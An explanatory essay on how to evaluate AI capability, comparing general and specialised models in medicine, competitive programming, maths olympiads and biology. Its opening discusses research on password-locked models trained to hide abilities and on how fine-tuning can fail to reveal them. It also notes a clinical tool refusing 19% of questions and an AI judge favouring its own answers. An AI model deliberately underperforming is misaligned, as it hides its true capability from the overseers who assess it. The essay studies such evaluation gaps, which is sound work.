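Anwar and colleagues say that fine-tuning cannot rigorously establish that a model lacks an ability. The password experiments show that it can fail, for example, when the demonstrations are poor. When Greenblatt and colleagues used answers from a weaker model, Llama 7B, their locked models did better than Llama but often scored far below what they achieved with the password, however many demonstrations they saw. A score that has stopped rising may therefore reflect the limits of the demonstrations rather than of the model. Greenblatt and colleagues think this weakens Anthropic's 2024 tests of Claude 3, which relied on demonstrations from an earlier Claude. The problem gets worse as models become more capable than the people who write their demonstrations.

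Too little data is another cause, and an evaluator can't know in advance how much is enough. One demonstration recovered most of the hidden ability in programming, but stopping at one would have missed most of it on the multiple-choice questions.

RL doesn't need good demonstrations, but it fails if the model never produces a right answer. Greenblatt and colleagues warn that this failure may be more common outside their experiments, because their locked models were at least imitating good answers, however badly. In those experiments, supervised fine-tuning on mediocre demonstrations followed by RL often reached high scores faster than RL alone.

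Gains on the training tasks may also fail to carry over to the test tasks. In the password experiments, training on subjects outside the locked set did little to unlock the subjects inside it. *OMEGA* (2025) used RL to train models on pairs of mathematical skills. The models often scored above 69% on each skill separately but almost always failed when a problem needed both. In *Select and Improve* (2026), RL taught a model to solve chains of three to five linked problems only if its earlier training had included chains of two.

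This failure doesn't always occur. In *How Does RL Post-training Induce Skill Composition?*, Park, Kaur and Arora (2025) trained models on puzzles where the task is to reach a target with a sum that uses given numbers. The models then solved puzzles that had more numbers, and puzzles whose solutions had structures not seen in training. Still, an evaluator who trains a model on the parts of a job and tests it on the whole job may record a failure that better-chosen training would reverse. *Compositional Reasoning in Language Models under Reinforcement Learning Post-Training* (2026) recommends training on tasks that combine the skills, and reports that this also improved the separate skills. For the café, that means training on complete tax returns instead of separate exercises in adding columns and looking up rates.

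Finally, fine-tuning can lower a model's score when it gets many attempts at each problem. Chen and colleagues trained a model on the same problems for 20 rounds. Between the fifth round and the last, its single-attempt score on two difficult benchmarks rose only from 37.3% to 37.7%, while its 256-attempt score fell from 75.2% to 70.6%. An attacker who can check answers automatically and try hundreds of times might therefore do better with an earlier version of the model, or with the original. Evaluators who make a claim about the most such an attacker could achieve should test those versions too, with the same number of attempts, and report the best result.

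## General models against specialised systems in medicine

Besides fine-tuning a model, companies that build AI for doctors choose what text to give it before it answers and how to set out the answer.

*Can Generalist Foundation Models Outcompete Special-Purpose Tuning?* (Nori, Lee and colleagues, 2023) reports that early biomedical models such as PubMedBERT and BioGPT, which were trained on research papers, had a clear advantage over the general models of their time. Google later made Med-PaLM 2 by fine-tuning a general model, PaLM 2, on medical questions.

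Retrieval does not change the model's parameters. The software searches a collection of medical literature and adds the passages that best match the question to the prompt. *Evaluating the First CE‐Marked LLM‐Based Chatbot for Evidence‐Based Neurology* describes a stricter version called whitelisting, in which the model can search only sources that its developer has approved. OpenEvidence, a question-answering service for clinicians, lists agreements with the *New England Journal of Medicine* and *JAMA* (Exame, *OpenEvidence*, 2026). The company says that 65% of US doctors use the service.

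Retrieval can also mislead a model. Sensible Medicine's *Behind the Magic* explains that a standard search ranks articles by how closely they match the question, not by their quality or date. The COURAGE trial challenged the practice of routinely opening blocked coronary arteries. For some years afterwards, papers favouring the procedure outnumbered the new evidence, so a standard search would have returned mostly the older view.

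An answer's format matters because a doctor has to check it quickly. OpenEvidence cites its sources and now grades the published evidence behind an answer from A to D, according to TechTarget's *OpenEvidence adds real-time evidence quality grading to AI*. In *Generalist Versus Specialist* (Spichak, 2026), the paediatrician Joel Selanikio says he gets better answers from OpenEvidence than from leading general models, partly because of its layout and references.

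### Medprompt against Med-PaLM 2

In 2023, Med-PaLM 2 held the best published score on MedQA, a set of multiple-choice questions in the style of the US medical licensing exam. It answered 86.5% correctly, while GPT-4, with five fixed examples in its prompt, answered 81.4% correctly. From these scores alone, an evaluator would have attributed the five-point difference to Med-PaLM 2's medical training.

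Nori and colleagues, most of whom worked at Microsoft, then improved the prompting without changing GPT-4's parameters. Their method, Medprompt, has three parts:

1. GPT-4 works through the benchmark's training questions and writes out its reasoning. The software keeps the reasoning only where the final answer is right.
2. For each test question, the software finds the five most similar training questions and puts them in the prompt with GPT-4's reasoning.
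3. GPT-4 answers the test question five times, with the options in a different order each time, and the most common answer wins.

With Medprompt, GPT-4 scored 90.2% on MedQA. Written reasoning contributed about 3.4 points, and the chosen examples and the repeated attempts contributed about 2.2 each. Nothing in the method is specific to medicine. Medprompt raised scores by an average of 7.3 points on tests in subjects such as law, accounting and nursing, about the same as on the medical sets. It also did not depend on using more computation than the specialised Med-PaLM 2, which used as many as 44 model calls per question.

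The researchers guarded against overfitting by setting aside 20% of the questions in each dataset until the end. GPT-4 averaged 91.3% on these questions and 90.6% on those used during development, so the gain doesn't seem to come from tuning to particular questions. The researchers could not rule out that GPT-4 had seen some of the questions in its original training.

Nori and colleagues say that GPT-4 with Medprompt beat every other model on all nine medical datasets. This slightly overstates the results in their table, where GPT-4 tied with Med-PaLM 2 at 95.2% on one dataset and led by 0.2 points, or one question in 500, on another.

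Medprompt refuted the claim that a general model needed medical fine-tuning to match Med-PaLM 2 on these exams. It didn't show that fine-tuning is useless, because GPT-4 and PaLM 2 were different models, and a version of GPT-4 fine-tuned on medicine might have done better. GPT-4 also had some specialised help, since its worked examples came from the exams' training questions.

Later comparisons often have the same weakness. Cardenal-Antolin, Fellay and colleagues (2025), in *HIVMedQA*, tested seven general and three medical models on questions about HIV care, and Google's general model Gemini 2.5 Pro did best on most measures. The journal version, *Benchmarking large language models for HIV medical decision support*, warns that this result is not evidence against medical fine-tuning, because the models also differed in age, scale and overall ability. Size and cost also matter when choosing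 a model. *An open vision-language model for diverse medical applications* reports that MedGemma, a small medical model, beat much larger general models on tasks with medical images.

### Two studies with opposite results

In June 2026, two studies compared general models with the clinical AI tool OpenEvidence, and their results differed on which performed better. *Nature Medicine* published the first, *General-Purpose Large Language Models Outperform Specialized Clinical AI Tools on Medical Benchmarks*, along with a *Peer Review File* containing the reviewers' comments and the authors' replies. Vishwanath and colleagues at NYU Langone, a New York hospital system, tested GPT-5.2, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6 against OpenEvidence and UpToDate Expert AI, the chatbot of a long-established clinical reference service.

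The general models did better on 500 MedQA questions and on 500 items from HealthBench, OpenAI's benchmark of health conversations. They also did better on 100 real questions that clinicians had put to the hospital's private version of GPT. Twelve doctors marked the answers to the real questions without knowing which system had written them. Three doctors scored each answer from 1 to 4 for correctness, completeness, safety and clarity. The average scores were:

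| System | Average score out of 4 |
|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 3.62 |
| GPT-5.2 | 3.54 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 3.52 |
| Google AI Overview | 3.27 |
| OpenEvidence | 3.24 |
| UpToDate Expert AI | 3.17 |

Google AI Overview, the free summary that appears above Google's search results, served as a baseline. All 12 doctors ranked the general models above the two clinical products. The doctors found no significant difference in harmful content or invented facts.

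The real questions were added in response to peer review. The original preprint, *Generalist Large Language Models Outperform Clinical Tools on Medical Benchmarks* (Vishwanath, Ghosh and colleagues, 2025), used only MedQA and HealthBench. A reviewer objected that OpenAI had developed HealthBench as well as the model that marked the answers and the model that scored highest. The revised study used a panel of three AI models to mark the HealthBench answers, but these were the same three general models it was testing. Vishwanath, Ghosh and colleagues agreed with the reviewer that the doctors' marks should count as the main evidence.

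The second study is a preprint by Feng, Patel and colleagues (2026), *Expert Evaluation of Clinical AI Tools on Real Point-of-Care Clinical Queries*. It used 620 questions, called Real-POCQi, that doctors had typed into OpenEvidence. For each question, a doctor in the relevant specialty saw two unlabelled answers and said which was better, and by how much, on accuracy, clinical usefulness, quality of sources, ease of checking and completeness. The study collected 1,156 comparisons from 149 doctors, covering OpenEvidence, GPT-5.5, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude Opus 4.8.

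The main measure was the win difference:

win difference = (wins − losses) / number of comparisons

A system's win difference is 100% if it always wins and zero if it wins as often as it loses. In the main analysis, which used answers without citations, OpenEvidence's win difference was 24.7% for accuracy and between 26% and 39% on the other four measures. For accuracy, Claude's and Gemini's win differences were close to zero, and GPT-5.5's was −21.1%.

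The 24.7% figure reflects doctors' preferences, not how much more often OpenEvidence was right. Against GPT-5.5, for example, doctors preferred OpenEvidence's accuracy in 45.0% of comparisons and GPT-5.5's in 14.7%, and rated the two about equal in the rest. The median comparison took 127 seconds, which is enough time for an expert to form an opinion of two answers but rarely enough to look anything up.

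Feng and colleagues checked whether OpenEvidence's lead in accuracy survived under other conditions:

| Comparisons included | OpenEvidence's win difference for accuracy (95% interval) |
|---|---|
| Main analysis, no citations | 24.7% (18.4 to 30.8) |
| Answers with citations | 35.7% (27.8 to 43.5) |
| Only "much better" counted as a win | 9.6% (5.4 to 13.9) |
| OpenEvidence's answer was longer | 35.9% (29.5 to 42.1) |
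| OpenEvidence's answer was shorter | 17.2% (9.3 to 25.0) |
| Graders with an OpenEvidence account | 33.8% (27.3 to 40.4) |
| Graders without an account | 22.6% (15.4 to 29.7) |
| HealthBench questions | 14.1% (3.3 to 25.3) |

### Where the questions came from

In each study, the real questions came from people who were using the kind of system that did better. The NYU clinicians had chosen to ask a version of GPT, and the doctors in the second study had chosen OpenEvidence. Doctors may well use the two for different things. Adam Rodman, who directs AI programmes at a Boston research centre and took no part in the first study, told Spichak that he looks up drug doses in OpenEvidence but takes tricky cases to a general model. Many Real-POCQi questions are short look-ups, such as what size separates a lung nodule from a lung mass.

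The source of the questions probably explains some of the reversal. It can't easily explain all of it, because OpenEvidence also came first on the 187 HealthBench questions that Feng and colleagues used, and HealthBench was one of the tests it had lost in the first study. Its lead was smaller there than on its own users' questions, as one would expect if the source made some difference.

Feng and colleagues released their set of real questions with all the answers and ratings, but Vishwanath and colleagues published only a sample of theirs, so nobody can yet compare the two sets directly.

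### How the graders judged the answers

In the first HealthBench study, AI models marked each answer against a list of criteria, while in the second, doctors compared two answers directly. A reviewer of the first study pointed out that some communication marks might reward talking to patients, which the clinical products are not designed to do.

Bias among AI judges is another possible cause, but the evidence is mixed. Feng and colleagues had GPT-5.5, Gemini and Claude repeat the doctors' comparisons. GPT-5.5 strongly favoured its own answers, and the AI judges often disagreed with the doctors about the order of the lower-ranked systems, but they generally agreed with them about which system was best. Replacing doctors with AI judges would therefore not have been enough on its own to reverse the second study's result.

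Doctors marked the answers to the real questions in both studies, but on different qualities. Vishwanath and colleagues included clarity, on which OpenEvidence averaged 2.84. If the overall score is a plain average of the four qualities, leaving clarity out would raise OpenEvidence from 3.24 to about 3.37, which is still below the general models' overall scores but removes a good part of the gap. Feng and colleagues left out clarity and asked about sources and ease of checking, which suit a product built around medical literature.

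The two studies may disagree less about accuracy than their titles suggest. In one reply to the reviewers, Vishwanath and colleagues describe OpenEvidence's correctness as "comparable" and its weakness as one of communication. In another, they say that the general models formed a higher tier on every quality they measured. If the first description is right, the studies conflict mostly over how well OpenEvidence communicates its answers.

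Some of Feng and colleagues' separate measures may also reflect a general impression. OpenEvidence had a large lead for quality of sources even when the doctors saw no citations. The doctors must have judged this from the text alone, perhaps from the guidelines or trials that an answer named.

Individual ratings were noisy in both studies. In the first, doctors who marked the same answer usually came within a point of each other, but that is a loose standard on a four-point scale. Their agreement on a stricter statistic was only 0.10 to 0.20, where 1 is perfect. Any single mark is therefore unreliable, though averages over hundreds of ratings are less affected.

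### Answer length

Doctors in the second study tended to prefer longer answers. Every system had a positive win difference for accuracy when its answer was longer, and all three general models had a clearly negative one when their answer was shorter. GPT-5.5 wrote the shorter answer in 83.4% of its comparisons, so its short answers probably contributed to it finishing last.

Answer length doesn't explain why OpenEvidence came first. Its answers were about as long as Claude's and Gemini's, and doctors still preferred its accuracy when its answer was shorter.

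### Model versions and the way researchers reached them

Gemini 3.1 Pro had hardly changed between the studies, unlike the other general models. It got the highest marks on the NYU questions but then did worse than OpenEvidence on Real-POCQi. A decline in the general models therefore probably does not explain the different results. Either OpenEvidence had improved or the tests favoured different systems.

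OpenEvidence may well have improved between the two studies. The NYU group collected OpenEvidence's answers to the real questions in February 2026, and Feng and colleagues used the version available on 15 June. OpenEvidence gives no version numbers, so outsiders can't tell what changed in those four months.

The MedQA and HealthBench comparisons in the first study have a more definite problem with dates. According to the *Peer Review File*, the researchers tested the clinical products on these questions between September and November 2025. During peer review they replaced the general models with newer ones, tested in February 2026, but appear to have kept the clinical products' older answers. This gave the general models several extra months of development. It didn't affect the real questions, which all the systems answered in February.

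The studies also accessed OpenEvidence in different ways. Vishwanath and colleagues typed questions into its website because, they said, it had no public API. They used APIs for the general models, with web search on. A reviewer called this comparison unfair because a website can add hidden instructions or cut answers short. Feng and colleagues had access to an OpenEvidence API and used it to avoid the formatting faults that can occur when copying answers from the website.

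That difference could have affected the marks for clarity. Vishwanath and colleagues sorted doctors' comments on low marks, and 13 of the 18 complaints about disorganised answers concerned OpenEvidence. If copying spoiled the layout, some of those complaints would be about the experiment and not the product. When the reviewer suggested matching the format across systems, Vishwanath and colleagues declined because layout affects how useful an answer is to a clinician. That is a good reason when testing the product as doctors see it, provided the doctors who marked the answers saw the same layout as users.

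### OpenEvidence's part in the second study

OpenEvidence supplied the questions for the second study, helped plan the data collection, ran the survey and paid the doctors. None of the authors works for the company. They specified the statistical analysis in advance, and the statistician who carried it out did not know which system was which.

These precautions do less to prevent bias in the sample than in the analysis. OpenEvidence emailed 12,000 doctors, and 149 (1.2%) completed the survey. Doctors who like the company may have been more willing to answer its email. Hiding the names of the systems reduces this bias, but regular OpenEvidence users might still recognise its answers by their style. Graders with an OpenEvidence account favoured it more, but those without one also preferred it by a wide margin, so familiarity is unlikely to explain the whole result.

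A more serious problem is that OpenEvidence developed its product for the people who asked these questions. Feng and colleagues acknowledge this and say the result should not be very surprising. This match counts in the product's favour for a doctor who already asks such questions, but it makes the study a poor guide to other kinds of questions.

OpenEvidence has also accused the researchers behind the first study of a conflict of interest. It says they asked for access to its API for their own medical AI system, and that the paper appeared after it refused. Eric Oermann, the senior author, told Spichak that the group had disclosed its relevant interests and stood by its results. OpenEvidence also criticised the use of MedQA, because general models may have seen the questions in training, but has since advertised its own perfect score on the test. TechTarget's *OpenEvidence launches 4 medical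 AI models* reports that OpenEvidence's Darwin model answered all 660 questions correctly, while three general models scored between 99.1% and 99.7%. The general models missed only about two to six questions each, so MedQA is no longer useful for distinguishing such systems.

### What a poor score shows

The first study supports the claim that, in February 2026, three general models with web search answered the sort of questions NYU clinicians asked their in-house chatbot better than two clinical products did. The second supports the claim that, in June 2026, specialists preferred OpenEvidence's answers for the sort of questions its users ask. Both claims can be true because they concern different questions and dates. Neither study measured patients' outcomes, and Marzyeh Ghassemi, an MIT researcher whom Spichak interviewed, sees too little evidence to say that any of these systems improves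 them.

Neither study shows whether specialisation helps. Vishwanath and colleagues originally drew a broader conclusion, but after a reviewer objected they limited it to "particular tasks" and conceded that they could not say why the clinical products did worse. A product that combines excellent retrieval with a weak model could still do worse than a stronger model that searches the web. To isolate the effect of specialisation, researchers would need to test the same model with and without the medical training, retrieval or answer format.

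A poor score from a specialised product is weak evidence about AI in medicine as a whole. The first study shows that a product built for doctors isn't always the best AI can do for them. UpToDate Expert AI refused 19% of the NYU questions, while the general models refused between 1% and 3%. Someone who had tested only that product might have concluded that AI can't handle these questions. Scores in this study were also poor only by comparison, since even the lowest of the six systems averaged above 3, and the researchers counted marks of 3 and 4 as acceptable.

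A poor score from a general model may show only that nobody has adapted it to the task. GPT-5.5 came last on all five of Feng and colleagues' measures, probably partly because its answers were short. Telling it to write more fully might have helped, and METR's guidelines call for easy fixes of this sort. Feng and colleagues gave the general models little medical prompting, and they say their results are not an upper limit on what those models can do.

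When a hospital is choosing between products, a failure by a general model or a specialised system may be reason enough not to buy it. To claim that no AI can do a medical task, one would need evidence that the best systems of both kinds fail at it, even when the general models are given good prompts and the right literature.

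## Systems built for programming, mathematics and biology

Programming contests allow a cleaner test of specialisation than the medical studies did. Software marks every answer, so scores don't depend on a grader's judgement, and OpenAI and Nvidia have both published results for a model before and after adapting it for contests.

### o1-ioi and o3

The International Olympiad in Informatics (IOI) is a yearly programming contest for school students. Contestants write programs to solve six problems worth 100 points each. Each problem consists of subtasks of varying difficulty, and a program earns the points for every subtask whose hidden tests it passes. Contestants may submit up to 50 programs per problem.

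OpenAI built a system called o1-ioi for the 2024 contest. OpenAI's *Competitive Programming with Large Reasoning Models* (2025) describes how the company gave its general model o1 more RL on programming problems, then added rules designed by its engineers for choosing what to submit:

1. The model wrote 10,000 programs for each subtask.
2. It also wrote software that produced random test inputs. The system ran every program on these inputs and put programs with identical outputs into one cluster, since they probably solved the problem in the same way.
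3. The system scored each cluster. Programs lost points for failing tests, and a separately trained scoring function judged their quality. The engineers tuned the weights by simulating earlier olympiads.
4. The system submitted the best program from the best cluster, starting with the hardest subtask and rotating through the others.

Under the contest rules, o1-ioi scored 213 points out of 600, near the middle of the field. Fifty programs chosen at random would have scored 156 on average, so the selection rules added 57 points. When OpenAI raised the limit to 10,000 submissions per problem and dropped the selection rules, the score rose to 362.14, just above the gold-medal threshold of about 360. The model had therefore written programs good enough for gold, but the selection rules did not pick many of them. The score of 213 is the right evidence for a claim about competing in the IOI, but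 it understates how good the model's best programs were.

OpenAI also simulated contests on the website Codeforces, which gives each competitor a rating. The general model o1 scored 1673. The extra training raised its rating to 1807, discarding programs that failed the public example tests raised it to 2092, and using the full set of rules raised it to 2214. Discarding the failed programs added 285 points, more than the extra training and the other rules combined.

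OpenAI then tried o3, a later general model with much more RL, on the same six IOI problems. It wrote about 1,000 programs per problem, and OpenAI submitted the 50 that had taken the most computation to produce. These stayed within the submission limit and scored 395.64, which is above the gold threshold. During training, o3 had learned part of the strategy engineers designed for o1-ioi. It often wrote a slow, simple program and used it to check the output of a faster one.

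OpenAI ran o3 after the contest, but says that the model's training data ended before the contest and that OpenAI searched the data for the problems. Submitting the programs that took the most computation to generate is also a selection rule, though a much simpler one. The newer general model overtook the older specialised system, but the older system's rules might have raised o3's score as well, so the result doesn't show that specialisation had stopped being useful.

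### Nvidia's systems for IOI 2025 and 2026

Selection rules still made a large difference a year later. In *Scaling Test-Time Compute to Achieve IOI Gold Medal with Open-Weight Models*, Samadi, Ficek and colleagues (2025) used OpenAI's open model gpt-oss-120b on the IOI 2025 problems without further training. The model wrote 5,000 programs per subtask, and the system clustered them as OpenAI had. The model then compared programs from different clusters in pairs, as in a tournament. The winners scored 446.75 within the submission limit, enough for gold, while programs chosen at random scored 300.10. Choosing the programs with the longest reasoning, which is close to OpenAI's rule for o3, scored only 277.36, so a rule that works with one model can do worse than chance with another.

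*Post-Training Language Models for Gold-Medal Performance in Coding Competitions* (Ficek, Narenthiran and colleagues, 2026) separates the gains due to training from those due to a method called GenCorrect. In each round of GenCorrect, the model writes up to 200 programs for a problem, and the system submits ten that differ from one another. The system then puts the subtask scores and three of the earlier programs into the prompt for the next round. Five rounds use up the 50 submissions.

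Nvidia started from two of its own general models, Nano, with 30 billion parameters, and Ultra, with 550 billion. Their scores on IOI 2025, where gold required 438.3, were:

| Stage | Nano | Ultra |
|---|---|---|
| Original model, one attempt | 130 | 273 |
| After supervised fine-tuning, one attempt | 280 | 304 |
| After RL, one attempt | 291 | no RL |
| After one round of GenCorrect | 361 | 344 |
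| After five rounds of GenCorrect | 468 | 502 |

Training added 161 points to Nano's score, nearly all of them from supervised fine-tuning, and GenCorrect added another 177. Much of the second gain came from more attempts. With 200 attempts, no feedback and no limit on submissions, the trained Nano scored 461. The feedback mainly let it reach that level with 50 submissions.

Even with 200 attempts, the original Nano scored 272, less than the trained version scored with one. An evaluator who had only sampled the original model more often would have greatly underestimated what fine-tuning could achieve. Some of the credit belongs to DeepSeek-V4-Flash, a general model that wrote the 1.2 million worked solutions Nano learned from.

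On single attempts at IOI 2025, Nano scored 48.5% of the points and Ultra 50.7%, both below the 55.3% scored by the teacher, DeepSeek-V4-Flash. Another general model, GLM-5.2, scored 66.0%. Specialisation improved Nvidia's models a lot, but they were still worse than the best general model at writing one program. The main results give GenCorrect scores only for Nvidia's models, so GLM-5.2 might have beaten them all with the same method.

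For IOI 2026, Ficek and colleagues trained a new version of Ultra on solutions written by GLM-5.2. They stored its parameters at lower precision, which reduced its single-attempt score on the 2025 problems from 59.4% to 52.8% but made it 3.7 times as fast. They accepted the lower score to get more programs in the time available, and in the final round the system wrote 1,000 per problem instead of 200.

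Nvidia ran the system during the contest, before the problems were public, with the same limits on time, submissions and internet access as the students. It scored 535.4, above the best student's 498.27 and the gold threshold of 361.12. The system used up to 760 of Nvidia's processors. The IOI did not supervise the run or include it in the rankings. Five later runs with the standard form of GenCorrect averaged 521.72 and ranged from 495.0 to 545.8. The live score was within that range, so it is weak evidence that the last-minute changes helped.

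### Mathematics, from formal proofs to ordinary ones

The International Mathematical Olympiad (IMO) sets school students six problems worth seven points each. In 2024, two specialised Google DeepMind systems, AlphaProof and AlphaGeometry 2, together solved four of the problems and scored 28 points, which met the standard for a silver medal. According to *Advanced version of Gemini with Deep Think officially achieves gold-medal standard* (Luong and Lockhart, 2025), experts first had to translate the problems into formal languages such as Lean, in which software can check every step of a proof. The systems then ran for two to three days, whereas students get two sessions of four and a half hours.

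A year later, an advanced version of Google's Gemini Deep Think read the problems as the students did and wrote its proofs in ordinary language within the time limit. It solved five of the six problems and scored 35 points, enough for gold. OpenAI reported the same score for one of its models, which worked without the internet or other tools, according to Axios' *Google and OpenAI are vying for top AI mathlete* (2025).

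The Express Tribune's *Google, OpenAI earn gold at high school maths contest* (2025), which relays a Reuters report, describes both companies' systems as general-purpose reasoning models. This is only partly right for Google's. Luong and Lockhart say that Google gave this version of Gemini extra reinforcement learning on problem-solving and theorem-proving data, access to a collection of good solutions, and tips on IMO problems in its instructions. Google's result shows that a language model no longer needed formal languages to win gold, but it is weaker evidence about the Gemini that customers could buy at the time.

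The results from these three years also had very different markers:

| Year | System | Score out of 42 | Who marked the answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2024 | AlphaProof and AlphaGeometry 2 | 28 | Not part of the official marking of AI answers, which began in 2025 |
| 2025 | Gemini Deep Think, advanced version | 35 | IMO coordinators |
| 2025 | OpenAI's model | 35 | Three former IMO medallists |
| 2026 | Huawei's Celia and Xiaohongshu's dots.note-3.0 | 42 each | The IMO's official process |
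| 2026 | Claude Fable 5, GPT-5.6 Sol, Kimi K3 and a system from Axiom Math | 42 each | AI agents based on Claude |

OpenAI did not officially enter the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad (IMO). Analytics India Magazine reports that OpenAI's three markers graded each solution independently. Even official marking covers only the proofs. Luong and Lockhart acknowledge that the IMO did not check Google's model or how the company had run it, so readers have to rely on Google's account of both.

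Models from Huawei and Xiaohongshu got perfect scores in the 2026 contest, as did seven of the 666 students, according to HotNews.ro's *Două modele AI au obținut 100% la cel mai prestigios concurs* (2026), which is based on an Agence France-Presse report. AI companies received the problems after the students had finished and had to return their answers by a deadline, without human help. The article doesn't say how far Huawei and Xiaohongshu had adapted their models to the contest, so the scores don't show how an unadapted model would do.

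The test of Claude Fable 5, GPT-5.6 Sol and Kimi K3 is closer to that question, because all three are general models. Deedy Das, an investor at Menlo Ventures, ran the test himself, and Jurnalul's *Inteligența artificială a luat scor perfect la Olimpiada Internațională de Matematică* (2026) points out that much of the press treated his results as equal to the official ones. An AI marker can accept a flawed proof, and in this test Claude-based agents marked Claude's work. Still, these models did better than AlphaProof and AlphaGeometry 2 did in 2024 unless the markers missed errors worth at least 14 points, the value of two whole problems.

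### Protein structure and the problem of output

A protein is a chain of amino acids that folds into a three-dimensional shape. AlphaFold, a specialised model from Google DeepMind, takes the sequence of amino acids and predicts where the atoms will be. A chat model could write out thousands of coordinates as text, but its training gives it little practice at getting them right.

In *The limits of bio-molecular modeling with large language models*, Xu, Zhou and colleagues (2026) gave 13 language models a set of 26 tasks. One was to predict the folded structure of 145 proteins, and none of the models could complete it. The models included GPT-5-mini, DeepSeek-V3.1 and some trained on biomedical data. AlphaFold had already been predicting protein structures for years when the paper appeared, so the result doesn't show that AI can't do so. The failure also has no bearing on AlphaFold itself,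 which has different training and a different kind of output. In medicine, a chatbot's failure is at least some evidence about clinical products, because those also answer questions in words.

Newer general models can predict parts of a protein's structure. In *General-purpose language models are neurosymbolic reasoners able to annotate proteins from sequence*, Mungall and Joachimiak (2026) gave four models the sequences of recently published proteins, but no tools. For each amino acid, the models had to say whether it belonged to a helix, a strand or neither. They also had to name pairs of amino acids that are far apart on the chain but touch in the folded protein.

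On 12 proteins with no close match among the older published structures, Claude Fable 5.2 was right about 76% of the amino acids, Claude Opus 5.5 about 73% and Gemini 4 Neon about 69%. Always giving the most common answer would have scored 57%. Fable 5.2 was also correct on 37% of the pairs it named, Opus 5.5 on 19% and Gemini 4 Neon on 28%, compared with 2% by chance. The older Claude Opus 4.6 scored 54% on the first task, worse than always giving the most common answer, and 8% on the second. Someone who had tested only Opus 4.6 would have missed most of this ability, although the comparison between generations is rough because the models' settings also differed. Mungall and Joachimiak did not run AlphaFold on these proteins and do not claim that the models match it, and locating a protein's helices gives much less detail than locating its atoms.

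One way around the output problem is to attach a structure predictor to a language model. In *Calpha*, Liu, Shi and colleagues (2026) trained a version of the language model Qwen that can either reply in text or pass its internal signals to SimpleFold, an existing structure predictor. The combined system can produce the structure of a single protein chain. The training lowered the model's accuracy on a set of general questions from 77.4% to 70.3%.

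Feeding the internal signals of specialised models into language models is also difficult. *AI Mindmeld* (2026) describes experiments in which the language models sometimes mistook a protein's signal for a familiar word. Asking them to explain their reasoning before answering made their predictions of protein properties worse, although this helps with many other tasks.

In a simpler arrangement, one of those that *AI for Biologists* (2026) describes, the language model calls the specialised model as a tool and reads the result as text. When Xu and colleagues gave DeepSeek-V3.1 and Llama-3.1-8B tools for predicting properties such as solubility in water, both models improved. Without the tools, some of their numerical answers were very inaccurate. With them, the two models performed about equally well overall, although DeepSeek has more than 50 times as many parameters. This suggests that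 the accuracy came mostly from the tools, but to confirm it the researchers would have needed to compare the tools' own predictions with the combined results.

### A language model and a specialist, apart and together

Palayew, Wang and Bader (2025), in *Towards Applying Large Language Models to Complement Single-Cell Foundation Models*, made that comparison for a different task, identifying a cell's type from the activity of its genes. The specialised model, scGPT, was trained on data from more than 33 million cells. The general model was OpenAI's o3-mini, which received a list of the cell's genes in order of activity. In the combined system, scGPT proposed the three most likely cell types and the language model chose one, with instructions to take scGPT's first choice if unsure.

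The researchers tested 100 cells from each of three datasets. The percentages they identified correctly were:

| System | Pancreas cells | Myeloid (immune) cells | Cells from a multiple sclerosis study |
|---|---|---|---|
| scGPT alone | 78.0 | 51.0 | 75.0 |
| o3-mini alone | 98.0 | 39.3 | 47.3 |
| o3-mini choosing from scGPT's list | 93.0 | 53.0 | 76.3 |
| GPT-4o choosing from scGPT's list | 92.0 | 48.0 | 69.0 |

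The general model did better on the pancreas cells but worse on the multiple sclerosis data, so the conclusion of an evaluator who tested only one dataset would have depended on which one they chose. Palayew and colleagues say it is hard to know in advance which model will suit a new dataset.

The combination of scGPT and o3-mini was the most dependable of the four, but on pancreas cells it did worse than o3-mini alone, perhaps because the right answer was sometimes missing from scGPT's list. On the other two datasets, it beat scGPT by only one or two cells in 100, which could easily be chance. Adding a language model can also make results worse. GPT-4o, an older model without o3-mini's training in reasoning, sometimes rejected correct suggestions, and its combination with scGPT did worse than scGPT alone on two of the datasets.

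The comparison is also a little unfair to scGPT, because the researchers used it without fine-tuning, matching each cell to the ten most similar labelled ones. They cite 96.8% accuracy on the pancreas data for a fully fine-tuned scGPT, though that figure comes from the whole test set instead of 100 cells. Specialised models can have an elicitation gap too, and here it may account for most of o3-mini's 20-point lead.

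### How soon general models catch up

General models often later match what a specialised system has done, but the delay varies. In programming, o3 passed o1-ioi's contest score within months. In mathematics, a general model with some extra training passed the specialised systems of 2024 after a year. In biology, AlphaFold 2 accurately predicted protein structures in 2020. Six years later, Mungall and Joachimiak were still asking general models for only parts of a structure, and the models got many of those wrong.

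The form of the answer probably explains much of the difference. Programs and proofs are text, which language models already produce, while a protein structure is a set of positions in space. A shortage of correct answers to train on is a less likely cause, because laboratories have published many protein structures. Three cases are too few to establish a general rule, though, and all three are famous successes. There may be many specialised systems that no general model has matched and that nobody has thought to compare with one.

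Someone predicting whether chatbots will soon do what a specialised system does now should therefore look at that system's inputs and outputs. If both are text, chatbots may soon be able to do the same work. If not, a general model may need to call on a specialised one, and the claim to test is then about the two together.

Specialised models have narrow inputs and outputs. BioCLIP-2 identifies species from photographs but cannot take questions as input. *How Finely Can Vision-Language Models See Biology?* (2026) used it as an upper reference point for general models, and had to derive its answers about broader groups from its species predictions. BioCLIP-2 identified the species correctly only 54.5% of the time. Some species look identical in a single photograph, so some of its errors may be due to the photographs rather than the model.

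A specialised system can also remain the sensible choice after a general model has matched its performance. In *Protein Design with Agent Rosetta* (2026), a language model using the modelling software Rosetta produced protein designs about as good as those of two specialised models, ProteinMPNN and BoltzGen. The specialised models cost almost nothing to run by comparison.

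## What a negative result rules out

Suppose an engineer spends a week on the café's tax problem. She tries six prompts, two scaffolds and a little fine-tuning, and the model never gets a quarter's figures right to the cent. Her result shows only that those methods failed on those records. People will want to draw the much wider conclusion that nobody with a similar budget could get the model to do the job.

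To state the difference exactly, call each full combination of prompt, tools, scaffold, training and number of attempts a method, and let S(m) be the model's true success rate with method m. Let M(B) be the set of all methods that someone with budget B could use, where the budget includes skill, time and access as well as money. The model's capability at that budget is its success rate with the best method in the set:

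C(B) = the largest S(m) for any m in M(B)

The evaluator tries only some of these methods, a smaller set T. The best method in T can't be better than the best method in M(B), so:

the largest S(m) for any m in T ≤ C(B)

The best result from a test is therefore a lower bound on capability. If one of the engineer's methods works 90% of the time, C(B) is at least 90%, however badly the others did. But if her best method works 10% of the time, C(B) could be anything from 10% to 100%. A ceiling claim is that C(B) is below some level, which a lower bound can't prove. A product claim doesn't have this problem because it concerns only one method.

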